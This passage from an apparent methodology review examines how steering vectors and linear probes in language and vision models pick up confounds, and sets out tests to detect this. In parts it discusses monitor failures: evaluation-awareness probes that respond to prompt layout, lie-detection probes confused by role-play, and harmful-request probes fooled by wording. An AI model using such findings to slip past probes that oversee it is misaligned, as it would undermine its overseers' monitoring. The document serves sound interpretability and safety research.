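Two vectors built from eight stories agree poorly because both contain errors. Each is closer to the true direction than to the other vector, with a cosine of about √0.43 = 0.66, so the group averages are still about two-thirds as far apart along it as along the true direction. That is enough to rank most new stories correctly. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the direction is accurate enough to interpret or compare with other directions.

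The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much matching helps. It predicts a cosine of 0.98 for 500 unmatched stories per side, but the measured value for matched stories is 0.994 or higher, which would require a k of about 2.8. Matching stories by situation would then have the same effect as using nearly four times as many unmatched ones. This estimate uses published medians, and a direct comparison at equal numbers could give a different figure. Matching helps because the subtraction removes whatever a shared situation adds to both stories.

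*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* recommends about 150 examples for a stable vector. For most of its datasets, vectors from 150 examples had a cosine above 0.95 with a reference vector from 500. Scherbakov and colleagues' result for 128 stories is lower, but it compares two noisy vectors, which are less similar to each other than to an accurate reference. By the same reasoning as before, a cosine of 0.95 with an accurate reference corresponds to about 0.90 between two independent vectors. The two studies are therefore broadly consistent, and a few hundred matched examples are a reasonable target when the direction itself matters.

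Some concepts need more stories than others. The directions for truthfulness versus lying and loyalty versus betrayal were among the slowest 5% to stabilize in all three models. A small pilot can identify such pairs, since the AUROC from eight stories per side predicted fairly well which pairs would give stable directions (rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.82).

Similarity in vocabulary between the two sides was the best simple predictor of how slowly the vectors settled, with rank correlations of about 0.6 in all three models. A large difference in wording should be easy to measure precisely, so a vector may settle quickly because the generator used different words for the two sides, rather than because the network represents the concept especially clearly.

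### Stable vectors with the wrong label

More stories make a vector more stable, but they cannot correct a mistake that all the stories share. The clearest demonstration comes from *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026), which studied whether a language model can tell that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of presenting the same task as ordinary use. Each of the 36 combinations gives a vector from the ordinary-use prompts to the test prompts. Vectors for the same combination, built from separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while vectors for different combinations had an average cosine of only 0.37.

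Most of what the vector contained came from the wording, but a researcher who tried only one combination would have found the vector almost perfectly reproducible, since a single task was enough to recover it with a cosine of 0.99. Across four models of different sizes, Noël kept the same announcement of a test and changed only the wording for ordinary use. The correlation between model size and the vector's score moved from +0.94 to −0.82, reversing the apparent finding that larger models are better at recognising tests.

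Scherbakov and colleagues seem to contradict this, because their vectors hardly changed across five prompt formats for the stories, with average cosines between 0.92 and 0.97 for one of the models. But they used the same format on both sides of each comparison, so most of its effect cancelled out. Noël varied the wording that distinguished the two sides, so its effect stayed in the vector.

In model-written stories, the wording that distinguishes the two sides depends on the generator. In Scherbakov and colleagues' data, vectors from two halves of the stories, each mixing both generators, had a cosine of at least 0.994. When they split the stories by generator instead, the cosine fell to about 0.87. Sampling error can't explain the drop, since every vector came from 500 stories per side. Vectors from one generator's stories still classified the other's almost perfectly, with a median AUROC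 of at least 0.993, so classification scores would not have revealed the change.

Even 0.87 may overstate the agreement about the concept. Both generators worked from the same descriptions and the same two sample answers, so any habit that the prompt encourages will appear in both halves. The Toronto group's envy texts show how this can happen. Their definition of envy includes the word "discontent", which the word filter did not exclude. Two of the five positive envy texts in the appendix contain the word, and none of the five negative texts do. If the pattern runs through the whole set, every random half of the data will give a vector that responds partly to discontented people, whether or not they envy anyone.

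van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested the effect of the generator on emotion vectors. They had two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, write stories for the same 171 emotions, and then ran both sets of stories through both models. The table gives each combination's highest correlation with human ratings at any layer:

| Network under study | Author of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
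|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The correlation for valence barely depended on which model wrote the stories. For arousal, the choice of writer mattered far more than the choice of network tested. Gemma's stories gave higher correlations in both networks, so the effect isn't just that each network does better on its own writing. A researcher with only the Apertus stories might have concluded that neither network represents arousal clearly. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma includes more physical signs of excitement in its stories, but have not checked this. They also used only nine stories per emotion, so the individual vectors are probably noisy.

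This limits what Hollowell's replication can show. Hollowell had Claude write 205,200 new stories following the original design, which was the right choice for comparing the two networks. Similar results suggest that both networks represent the stories similarly, but habits in Claude's writing could contribute to the similarity. Hollowell says that the vectors describe emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction. In a check of 300 stories, 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion, but clichéd stories could also pass this check.

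Much of the structure was also present before the network processed anything. Using only the fixed vectors for the words in the stories, Hollowell found a cosine of 0.96 between "afraid" and "scared", and a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of valence. The correlation for arousal was only 0.18 at that stage, but reached 0.67 two-thirds of the way through the network. The arousal result is therefore better evidence that the network computes something about emotion, although it is less stable than the valence result.

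The best remedy is to use sources that are unlikely to share quirks. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) describes a suitable design for models that accept both text and images. For each of six emotions, it builds separate vectors from stories by three generators, two collections of face photographs, and two kinds of generated image. A phrase that one generator uses often can't appear in a photograph, so whatever the vectors share is more likely to concern the emotion.

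### What retrieval from real text proves

A vector built from generated stories should also respond to the concept in text that wasn't generated for the study. Hollowell ran the emotion vectors over 47,274 documents and found that the highest-scoring passages generally matched the emotion. But for 51.5% of the emotion vectors, the single highest-scoring token was uninformative (a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the"), compared with 66.0% for 200 random directions. The emotion vectors did better than random directions, but by less than a few well-chosen examples would suggest.

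When a high-scoring document contained the name of the emotion, the peak fell on that word in only 9 of 148 cases. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy group peaked at the same place, the digit in a placeholder for someone's name. An odd peak doesn't prove that a vector is wrong, because earlier work found that language models partly store sentiment at punctuation marks and names. But Hollowell found that sixteen vectors for different kinds of fear mostly picked out the same passages and behaved like a single detector of racing hearts. On real text, the vectors for "frightened" and "scared" are therefore less distinct than their names suggest.

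Scherbakov and colleagues did a much larger search, scoring 128,000 conversations between people and chatbots and 128,000 passages from the web. They kept the 128 highest-scoring texts from each collection for each side of each pair. They then marked the places where the vector responded most strongly and asked another language model, gpt-oss-120b, whether the marked words expressed the concept. A text passed if at least one marked place clearly expressed it.

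Scherbakov and colleagues found at least one passing text for each of the 1,036 pairs in all three model families they studied. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each pair had 512 candidates across the two collections. If the judge accepted one text in a hundred by chance, a pair would have at least one passing text more than 99% of the time. The overall pass rate, between 49% and 54%, is more informative. But they give no comparable rate for random directions or randomly chosen texts, so we can't tell how much of that rate is due to the vectors. For a broad contrast such as formal against casual language, many random texts would pass.

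The judge's prompt also revealed the answer the researchers hoped for, because it named and described the concept and showed which words had been selected using the vector. A stricter test would mix in passages selected using other vectors and ask the judge which concept fits each passage best, without revealing where the passage came from. People should also check some of the judge's decisions, as the Toronto group did with GPT-4o's labels.

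The search shows that the vectors detect more than quirks of the generated stories. If a vector for deception responded only to, say, the way Qwen ends a fable, it would be unlikely for about half of its best matches in real conversations to involve deception. The search is much weaker evidence that the vector has the right name, because a vector for wrongdoing in general would also find plenty of lies. Scherbakov and colleagues acknowledge that a high score can come from a related direction. The search also covers only the highest-scoring texts, so it cannot show how many examples of deception the vector missed.

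Human labels on real text would address both problems. A researcher could sample texts from across the range of scores, add some that contain closely related concepts, and have people label them without seeing the scores. Texts about theft or cruelty without any lying would show whether a deception vector responds to wrongdoing in general, and deceptive texts with low scores would show what it misses. This is practical for ten concepts, but labelling even 200 texts for each of 1,036 pairs would take more than 200,000 judgements.

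## How concept labels come to carry confounds

A vector for wrongdoing in general can be mistaken for a deception detector. How this happens is easier to see if we start with properties that are either present or absent.

### The arithmetic of a confound

Suppose a test set contains 100 stories, half of them about envy, and that length matches the envy label 90% of the time:

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
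| Envy | 45 | 5 |
| No envy | 5 | 45 |

A probe that uses only length, labeling every long story "envy", gets 90 of the 100 right and misses the ten where length and label disagree. Testing it on held-out stories from the same collection doesn't reveal the problem, because length predicts envy equally well there. In a new collection where length and envy are unrelated, the probe's accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing.

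If story length matches the envy label in 90 of 100 test stories, a probe that detects only length scores 90% and gets the other ten stories wrong. A probe that detects envy with 90% accuracy, whatever the length, has the same overall score but gets about nine of those ten right. Only a tenth of the test set can therefore be used to distinguish the two probes. If length matched the label 99% of the time, only one story could be.

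A probe can also respond to both properties at once, and then even a perfect score says little. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows this with a concept T and a confound N, each equal to 0 or 1. One score is simply T. The other is T + αN, where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, the four combinations score as follows:

| Concept T | Confound N | T | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
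| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the mixed score, every input with the concept gets at least 1 and every input without it gets at most 0.5. Both scores therefore rank all the positives above all the negatives, so both have an AUROC of 1. But adding the confound to an input raises the mixed score by half as much as adding the concept does.

How much this matters depends on how the score is used. A cut-off at 0.75 still sorts every input correctly, but comparing average scores across two collections of stories can mislead a researcher. Suppose half the stories in each collection are about envy, and N stands for length. If 90% of the stories are long in one collection and 10% in the other, the averages are 0.95 and 0.55, and the first collection appears to contain far more envy.

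When α is above 1, a long story without envy ranks above a short one with it, but few of these errors show up if length and envy are correlated in the test data. When length matches the label 90% of the time, only 1% of the pairs that AUROC compares consist of a short story with envy and a long one without (0.1 × 0.1), so the AUROC is still 0.99. It would be 0.75 if length and envy were unrelated.

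### Why training produces a mixture

A probe can use a confound even when the concept alone is enough to sort the examples. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for a linear probe trained to leave the widest gap between the groups. They assume that the concept and the confound occupy separate neurons, and that the concept's neurons can sort every training example without error. Even under these favourable conditions, the probe uses the confound if it helps with the examples closest to the boundary. Logistic regression with no penalty on large weights tends towards the same solution when the groups are separable.

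In an invented example, neuron 1 tracks envy and neuron 2 tracks length. The last two columns give each story's distance from the boundary between the groups.

| Story | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Distance, using envy only | Distance, using both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint envy, long | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Strong envy, short | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| No envy but a close call, short | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
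| Clearly no envy, long | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both probes classify all four stories correctly. The envy-only probe's boundary is 1 away from the two difficult stories, while the boundary of the probe that weights envy and length equally is 1.41 away from all four, the widest margin possible here. Training therefore ends with half the weight on length. Length matches the label in only two of the four stories, so a researcher who checked the overall correlation between length and label would find none.

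The difference-of-means vector, by contrast, has no length component in this example, because the average length is the same in both groups. But when 90% of the envy stories and 10% of the others are long, subtracting the means leaves 0.8 of the length direction in the vector. If the two directions are equally strong and at right angles, changing the length then moves the score 0.8 times as far as changing the envy. Klein got a similar figure, about 0.75, for several kinds of probe on simulated activations with the same 90% agreement.

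### Where the correlation comes from

Sometimes a concept and its confound occur together in the world. In a collection of online biographies that Klein uses, 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women. With equal numbers of surgeons and nurses, a probe that detected only gender would identify the right occupation 88% of the time. The labels are correct, and collecting more biographies from the same source would not remove the confound.

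Sampling can create a correlation that does not exist in the world, especially when the positive and negative examples come from different sources. Researchers probing whether a language model can tell that it is being tested often take "evaluation" prompts from standard question sets and "deployment" prompts from chat logs. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after matching the lengths of the prompts, then tested it on prompts whose format and label disagreed. The probe classified 94.5% of chat messages as evaluation when a second model had rewritten them as multiple-choice questions or structured problems, but it classified 0.0% of the opening lines from a dialogue test as evaluation. Rewriting chat messages in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the prompt's layout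 rather than its style.

This is very close to the result expected from a probe that reads only the confound. The dialogue test gives the weaker of the two results, because the first line of a conversation may contain no sign that it comes from a test. One could also object that a chat message turned into a four-option question looks like a test question in every way the network can observe. Whether the probe misclassified it depends on whether "evaluation" refers to the prompt's appearance or its purpose.

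The choice of test images can also change a probe's score when the network stays the same. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) added the outline of a microscope lens to photographs of skin lesions and examined a network whose training images had no such outline. As they raised the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the test photographs from 0.30 to 0.94, the probe's score for the lens rose, reaching 12% of the total across 18 concepts. The activations would be expected to carry some information about the lens because it was visible in the photographs. But a researcher who took the score as a measure of how much the network relied on the lens would have reached different conclusions from different sets of photographs.

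The people or models who write the examples can also leave cues to the label. A well-known case is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one large dataset, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote a new sentence for each of the three labels. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) reports that a classifier could often predict the label from the new sentence alone, even though the label is defined by how that sentence relates to the caption.

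Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models the same instructions as the human writers. A classifier that saw only the new sentences labelled 72% of the human-written set correctly, and between 86% and 96% of the machine-written sets. Guessing would give a third. The models repeated certain ways of contradicting a caption. GPT-4 often put the people in a swimming pool, and "swimming" appears in roughly a third of its contradictions. Ten well-chosen words were enough for more than 60% accuracy on every machine-written set.

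Testing on another author's examples may not expose such cues. The classifier trained on human sentences did better on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on new human ones (72%), so GPT-4's sentences seem to contain the same cues as the crowd workers' sentences, and more consistently.

A different problem arises when a rule computes the labels from measurements that the network also receives. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, studied the SOFA score, which rates organ failure in intensive care. Its liver component runs from 0 to 4 and depends only on the level of bilirubin in the blood. A level above 1.2 mg/dl scores at least 1, and a level above 11.9 mg/dl scores 4. A simple statistical model given bilirubin and four other measurements reproduced the liver score perfectly using only bilirubin. Without bilirubin,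 its fit fell from 100% to 26%.

Hagmann and colleagues also trained a neural network on all 43 measurements, and it predicted the liver score with 97% accuracy. When they withheld bilirubin at test time, it predicted a score of 0 in 99.7% of cases. They argue that the network had learned only the score's definition and so missed other patterns in the data. They may be right, but a network trained without bilirubin from the start reached only 76% accuracy, about the share of cases whose true score is 0, so the other measurements may contain little further information about the score.

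The same problem affects labels for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The rule that Hagmann and colleagues used requires both a suspected infection and a SOFA score of at least 2, but only 522 of their 28,122 observations with a suspected infection had a lower score. Suspected infection alone therefore reproduced the label with a fit of 98%. An infection counts as suspected in the data when doctors give antibiotics and take blood cultures, so a probe for "sepsis" could succeed by detecting those decisions.

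Even well-balanced examples leave one source of confounding, because the network may represent two concepts in similar directions. In restaurant reviews, Klein found that the directions for good service and good food had cosines between 0.65 and 0.83, which is plausible because both involve approval. Because the directions overlap, a review that praises only the food will also get a higher service score. In Klein's simulated activations, where the concept and the confound were unrelated in training, increasing the overlap between their directions made most probes much more sensitive to the confound but changed their AUROC by at most 0.03.

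*Explaining Explainability* calls such concept vectors entangled, and warns that any measurement made with one will include the effect of the other concept. A high cosine between two vectors doesn't show why they are similar. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found similar vectors for "beard" and "necktie" in a collection of celebrity photographs. When they used the necktie vector to edit a face in an image generator, the face also acquired a moustache and glasses. They attribute the similarity to the photographs, where beards and neckties both occur mostly in pictures of men. More varied photographs might separate the two vectors, but they would not separate vectors for concepts that the network itself represents with similar directions.

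### Probes that never saw the concept

Most of these examples involve a confound that somebody already suspected. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues looked for a way to show that ordinary probes pick up confounds without having to name them first. They used the 148 visual concepts in ResNet50 described earlier, and did the following for each one:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without it.
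2. Run the probe on further images without the concept until it has wrongly accepted 50 of them.
3. Train a second probe to separate those 50 false positives from the original 50 negatives.
4. Test both probes on the same new images, half of which really do show the concept.

The second probe is trained without any labelled examples of the concept. For "horse", its positive examples are all images without horses that the first probe wrongly classified as horses. These probes were still right 74% of the time on average, against 81% for the ordinary ones. Guessing would give 50%, so they kept about three-quarters of the ordinary probes' advantage over chance. The two vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while the ordinary vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a cosine similarity of 0.44.

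Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations, but the accuracy figures support a slightly weaker conclusion. The researchers call a feature spurious if it helps to predict the concept but is not causally necessary for it. The false positives for "car" included roads and buildings, which fit this definition. Those for "dog" suggested that the probe had learned features of living animals. Such features are too broad to identify dogs, but they are not spurious by the researchers' definition, because every dog is an animal. Some false positives may also be images that contain the concept but were never labeled with it, since Broden combines collections whose annotators worked from different lists.

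The cosine is harder to interpret, because the procedure would produce some similarity even without a confound. The first probe selects the second probe's positive examples, so those examples tend to lie along the first probe's direction, including any noise in it. Both probes also use the same 50 negatives. If the groups differed only by chance, two difference-of-means vectors with the same negatives would still have a cosine of about 0.5, and logistic regression may well behave similarly. Repeating the procedure with probes trained on random labels would show how much of the 0.62 needs another explanation.

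### Locating what a probe responds to

To find out which parts of an image a probe relies on, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues split its score by position. The layer they used contains many channels, each of which is a small grid of activations covering the image. The probe multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds an offset b. The same sum can be grouped by position, with an equal share of the offset for each:

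contribution of a position = b / (number of positions) + sum over channels of (weight × activation)

The contributions add up exactly to the probe's score, and the researchers laid them over the photograph as a heat map. Ordinary probes for cars often highlighted wheels and the road, while those for buildings highlighted the upper corners of the picture, possibly because sky in the corners shows that a photograph was taken outdoors. The researchers found this pattern hard to spot with other kinds of visualisation. The maps are approximate because each position in a late layer can depend on a large area of the image around it.

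They also propose three kinds of measurement to report alongside accuracy:

- Hard accuracy is accuracy on images whose backgrounds the researchers have replaced with random ones that do not contain the concept.
- The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions that falls inside the outline that annotators drew around the object.
- Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe's score moves, relative to the total change in activations, when the researchers flip an image, remove its colour, add noise or replace its background. A value of 1 means that the score does not move.

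They compared several kinds of probe on the first two measures. One kind learns from the annotators' outlines which positions show the object, and another averages that vector with the ordinary one. The researchers trained each probe twice, first with a separate weight for every position and then with one weight per channel, so that a feature counts equally wherever it appears. Each cell gives the two results in that order. (The ordinary probe's accuracy differs from the earlier 81% because this was a separate run.)

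| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9%, 84.8% | 55.1%, 57.1% | 0.161, 0.186 |
| Difference of means | 80.4%, 82.3% | 53.5%, 53.9% | 0.143, 0.155 |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3%, 72.8% | 59.0%, 60.7% | 0.231, 0.225 |
| Average of logistic and outline vectors | 83.1%, 84.8% | 57.1%, 58.6% | 0.193, 0.205 |

Using one weight per channel improved nearly every result. The probe then has far fewer weights and can less easily use cues that depend on position, such as sky in the corners. The probes trained on outlines had the best hard accuracy but the worst ordinary accuracy, while the averaged vector did fairly well on both. The outline-trained probes also led on the segmentation score, but this is less impressive because the score uses the same kind of outline they learned from.

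The difference of means had the lowest hard accuracy, although Pahde and colleagues found that it came closest to the true direction of a planted artefact. Both results can hold because averaging cancels variation unrelated to the label but keeps everything correlated with it, including a confound. More training images improved the logistic probes but not the difference of means. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain that if 99 of 100 positive images share a background, one exception hardly changes the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that image.

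All the hard accuracies are close to the 50% expected from guessing, probably not only because of the probes. Some of the objects fill as little as 1% of the picture, so changing the background changes nearly all of the network's input. Object size also affects the segmentation score, because a probe whose contributions were spread evenly over the image would get a score equal to the object's share of the area. Without that baseline, it is hard to say whether 0.161 is low.

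Robustness is the least informative of the three, since a vector unrelated to the concept can also score high. Ordinary probes scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on the four changes, but in a layer with so many activations, a random direction would also score close to 1 because it would be nearly perpendicular to almost any change.

### When context belongs to the concept

Replacing the background assumes that the background is not part of the concept. This seems right for horses, since a horse on a beach is still a horse. But the rule that anything not causally necessary is spurious goes too far if applied strictly. Hardly any visible feature is necessary, since a horse with a clipped mane or with its legs hidden behind a fence is still a horse. Yet nobody would call a probe confounded for responding to manes and legs.

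A useful test for whether a feature is a confound is whether a competent annotator would keep the label after someone removes the feature. An annotator would still label a photograph "horse" after someone edited out the stable, so the stable is a confound. The annotator would drop the label if the horse were removed instead. For "hockey arena", the ice and the seats are most of what the label means, so removing them would change the annotator's answer.

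In language, this test sometimes gives no clear result. Klein treats negation words such as "not" as a possible confound for negative sentiment, because 64% of the negative product reviews in the training data contain one, compared with 30% of the positive ones. Replacing "doesn't work" with "fails" removes the negation without changing the opinion, but replacing "not good" with "bad" makes the opinion stronger. Negation is partly a confound and partly a way of expressing negative sentiment, so a probe for negative sentiment should respond to it to some extent.

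A probe for horses may respond to stables because its training images showed the two together, or because the network itself recognises horses partly by their stables. In the second case, the probe describes the network correctly. Horses in unusual places can help to distinguish the cases. If the network still recognises a horse on a beach but the probe does not, the probe has probably learned to detect stables. If both fail, the network may have no representation of horses that is independent of their usual surroundings.

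For abstract concepts, the definition may decide what counts as a confound. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, for example, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) studied lie-detection probes by asking three language models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. When the model says in character that the Earth is flat, it contradicts what it would say as an ordinary assistant but agrees with the character's view. The researchers count the statement as a lie because it could mislead a user whether or not the character believes it. Under their definition, a probe that follows the character's beliefs has learned a confound. Someone who wanted to know whether the character was sincere would say the same probe was working correctly.

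Other properties that correlate with truth are confounds under both definitions. Language models usually assign higher probability to true answers than to false ones, and honest answers usually comply with instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore wrote questions in which truth and compliance conflict. In one, the instruction is to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are (13) and [11]. A probe that scores [11] higher is probably detecting compliance rather than truth. But such tests can't determine whether the flat-earther is lying, so researchers have to decide that before they label the examples.

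## Testing a probe against a named confound

Once researchers decide what a label means, they can list the properties a probe might be detecting instead and test for them one at a time. The table lists six tests in the order researchers would normally run them. The last three require knowing which inputs have the suspected confound.

| Test | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
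| Random labels | Nothing new | A probe that succeeds by memorising | Every confound |
| Surface baseline | The raw inputs | Labels that word counts or length already predict | Confounds that simple features do not capture |
| Held-out groups | Inputs from several sources | Dependence on the quirks of one source | Confounds that all the sources share |
| Disagreeing cases | Labels for the confound | A confound that outweighs the concept | A confound with a smaller weight |
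| Fixed concept | Labels for the confound | Any consistent dependence on the confound | The size of the effect |
| Counterfactual edits | Edited inputs and a way to check them | How far the confound alone moves the score | Confounds that nobody edited |

### Random labels

A flexible probe can learn a task by itself, simply by memorising the answer for each word in its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control for this while probing ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a verb. Nothing about the language predicts these tags, so a probe can only memorise them. The gain over the control task is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. (Hewitt and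 Liang call this "selectivity", but it has nothing to do with the selectivity of a neuron.)

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer of neurons reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a gap of 4.5 points, so memorisation could easily account for its 0.1-point lead on the real tags. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on the real tags than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but a smaller gap (26.0 points against 31.4), probably because individual words are easier to identify in the first layer.

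*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the real and random tasks are too different. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is memorisation. So the gain doesn't measure how much grammar the activations contain, though it is useful for comparing probes.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) still uses control tasks. It defines decodability as the real score minus the control score, and tracks it for 12 concepts during the training of two language models. Control tasks suit concepts that belong to words, such as parts of speech, because the same words recur in the test data and a probe can score well by memorising their labels. A whole story about envy normally occurs only once, so memorising its label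 doesn't help with new stories, and a probe trained on shuffled labels scores at chance however flexible it is. For whole texts, the control mainly catches mistakes in the procedure, such as choosing the best of many layers on the test set.

Random labels cannot reveal a confound, because shuffling breaks the label's link to both the confound and the concept. In the earlier set of 100 stories, length matches the envy label 90% of the time. A probe that detects only length is right on 90% of the real labels and about 50% of the shuffled ones, a gain of about 40 points. A probe that detects envy with 90% accuracy has the same gain. A high gain therefore shows only that the activations contain something that correlates with the labels, although Barez and colleagues write that it indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

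Researchers can adapt the control to test for one confound, here length, by shuffling the labels separately among the long stories and among the short ones, so that 45 of the 50 long stories still have the envy label. A probe that detects only length then scores 90% on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its gain is zero. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this design for probes on activations from a model's written reasoning, where the suspected confound is position in that reasoning. With labels shuffled within each position, all 50 probes still had a positive gain, which averaged 0.284 in AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

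### A baseline that sees only the surface

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained a probe on the activations of a small Llama model to recognise ten emotions in short descriptions of situations. The probe was right 63.6% of the time, against 10.6% with shuffled labels. A classifier that used only word counts, with extra weight on words that are rare in the collection (TF-IDF), was right 54.6% of the time. The probe therefore beat the vocabulary-only classifier by 9 points. With 800 test texts, the 95% interval for that lead is roughly 4 to 14 points, treating the two accuracies as independent.

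The probe's lead over word counts also varied between emotions. The probe separated "furious" from "grateful" with 98.0% accuracy, against 87.5% for word counts, but for "afraid" and "terrified" it did slightly worse (60.3% against 61.4%). A researcher who saw only the overall figure might have concluded that the network represents all ten emotions separately.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe's performance as evidence about the model only to the extent that it exceeds that of the strongest baseline that sees only the text. Its baselines include word counts, question length, the number of digits and capitalised words, and subject area. The baseline should also get as many labels as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.904 with about 5,000 labels but only 0.836 with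 500, so giving the baseline fewer labels than the probe would have exaggerated the probe's lead.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) recommends combining random labels with the strongest surface classifier, and applies the combination to testing whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. Subtracting a baseline adds the baseline's own error to the result. When Braun re-estimated the correction for surface differences on new splits of the data, it varied more than the chance variation in the test itself. Including this extra uncertainty raised the p-value of the study's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

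Comparing a probe with a word-count baseline can't settle whether the probe relies on a confound. The baseline can do well because the words it counts express the concept itself, as "thanks" expresses gratitude. And a probe can beat the baseline by using a confound that word counts miss, such as the order of events in a story.

### Held-out groups

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, show that a random split between training and test data can hide a probe's failure to generalize. They probed seven models for writers' proficiency in a foreign language, using nine collections of essays in seven languages. Their score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large errors more than small ones. The probes averaged 0.587 on a random split but 0.379 on collections withheld from training. The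 probes' lead over a baseline that used the length of essays, sentences and words also shrank, from 0.141 to 0.043.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned regularities of particular collections, such as topic and language. The test can't show which of these the probes learned. The labels may also differ between collections, because some use the average of three raters' scores, another uses comparisons between essays, and another uses the level of the writer's course. Even a perfect probe for proficiency would lose accuracy between collections that were labeled differently.

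Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a larger drop with probes for harmful requests. Every probe in their comparison was at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the training sources, but the same probes were only between 0.0% and 43.4% accurate on two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts. Part of this drop may come from the cut-off. Both collections contain only harmful prompts, so a general fall in the scores would push many of them below the cut-off even if they still ranked above harmless ones. The AUROC on a mixture of unfamiliar harmful and harmless prompts would show whether that ranking held.

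*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a probe for reasoning errors that passes two tests for confounds. The first kept all versions of each problem together, in either the training or the test data, which changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. The second trained the probe on four types of error and tested it on the fifth, and the AUROC stayed above 0.91 whichever type was held out. The second test rules out a probe that detects only one type of error, but a probe that relied on a trace shared by all five types would still pass.

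Researchers have to split the data into sets that differ in the suspected confound. *CG-Probes* (2026), which grades patients' questions to a hospital, assigns each topic to only one of the training, validation and test sets, because a probe could otherwise grade a question about liver metastases by its topic alone.

### Cases where the concept and the confound disagree

Researchers can test for a confound directly by scoring the probe only on inputs where the concept and the confound predict opposite labels, such as short stories with envy and long stories without it. Klein computes the AUROC on these inputs. A value below 0.5 means the probe's ranking usually follows the confound rather than the concept. In an experiment on online comments, the most decodable probes for toxicity all scored below 0.5, so they tended to rank harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people above toxic comments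 that mentioned neither group.

To separate harmfulness from wording, Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request and keep its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Their probes still classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests as malicious. When GPT-4o also reworded the requests to remove the typical form, the probes correctly classified at least 82.7% of them as harmless. The wording of the request was therefore enough to trigger the probes.

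*Structured but Silent* (2026) reports on probes that identify which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, the probes were right 79.1% of the time, compared with about 62% for three classifiers given only the text.

### Dependence on the confound with the concept held fixed

A probe can rank every disagreeing case correctly and still respond to the confound, as the earlier mixture of a concept with half a confound does. To detect this, researchers compare inputs that have the same concept label. Among envy stories, the probe's score should not predict which are long, and the same should hold among the other stories. Klein's measure averages the two comparisons:

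leakage = ½ × ( |A₁ − 0.5| + |A₀ − 0.5| )

A₁ is the AUROC of the score for predicting the confound among inputs that have the concept, and A₀ is the same AUROC among inputs that lack it. Leakage ranges from 0 to 0.5.

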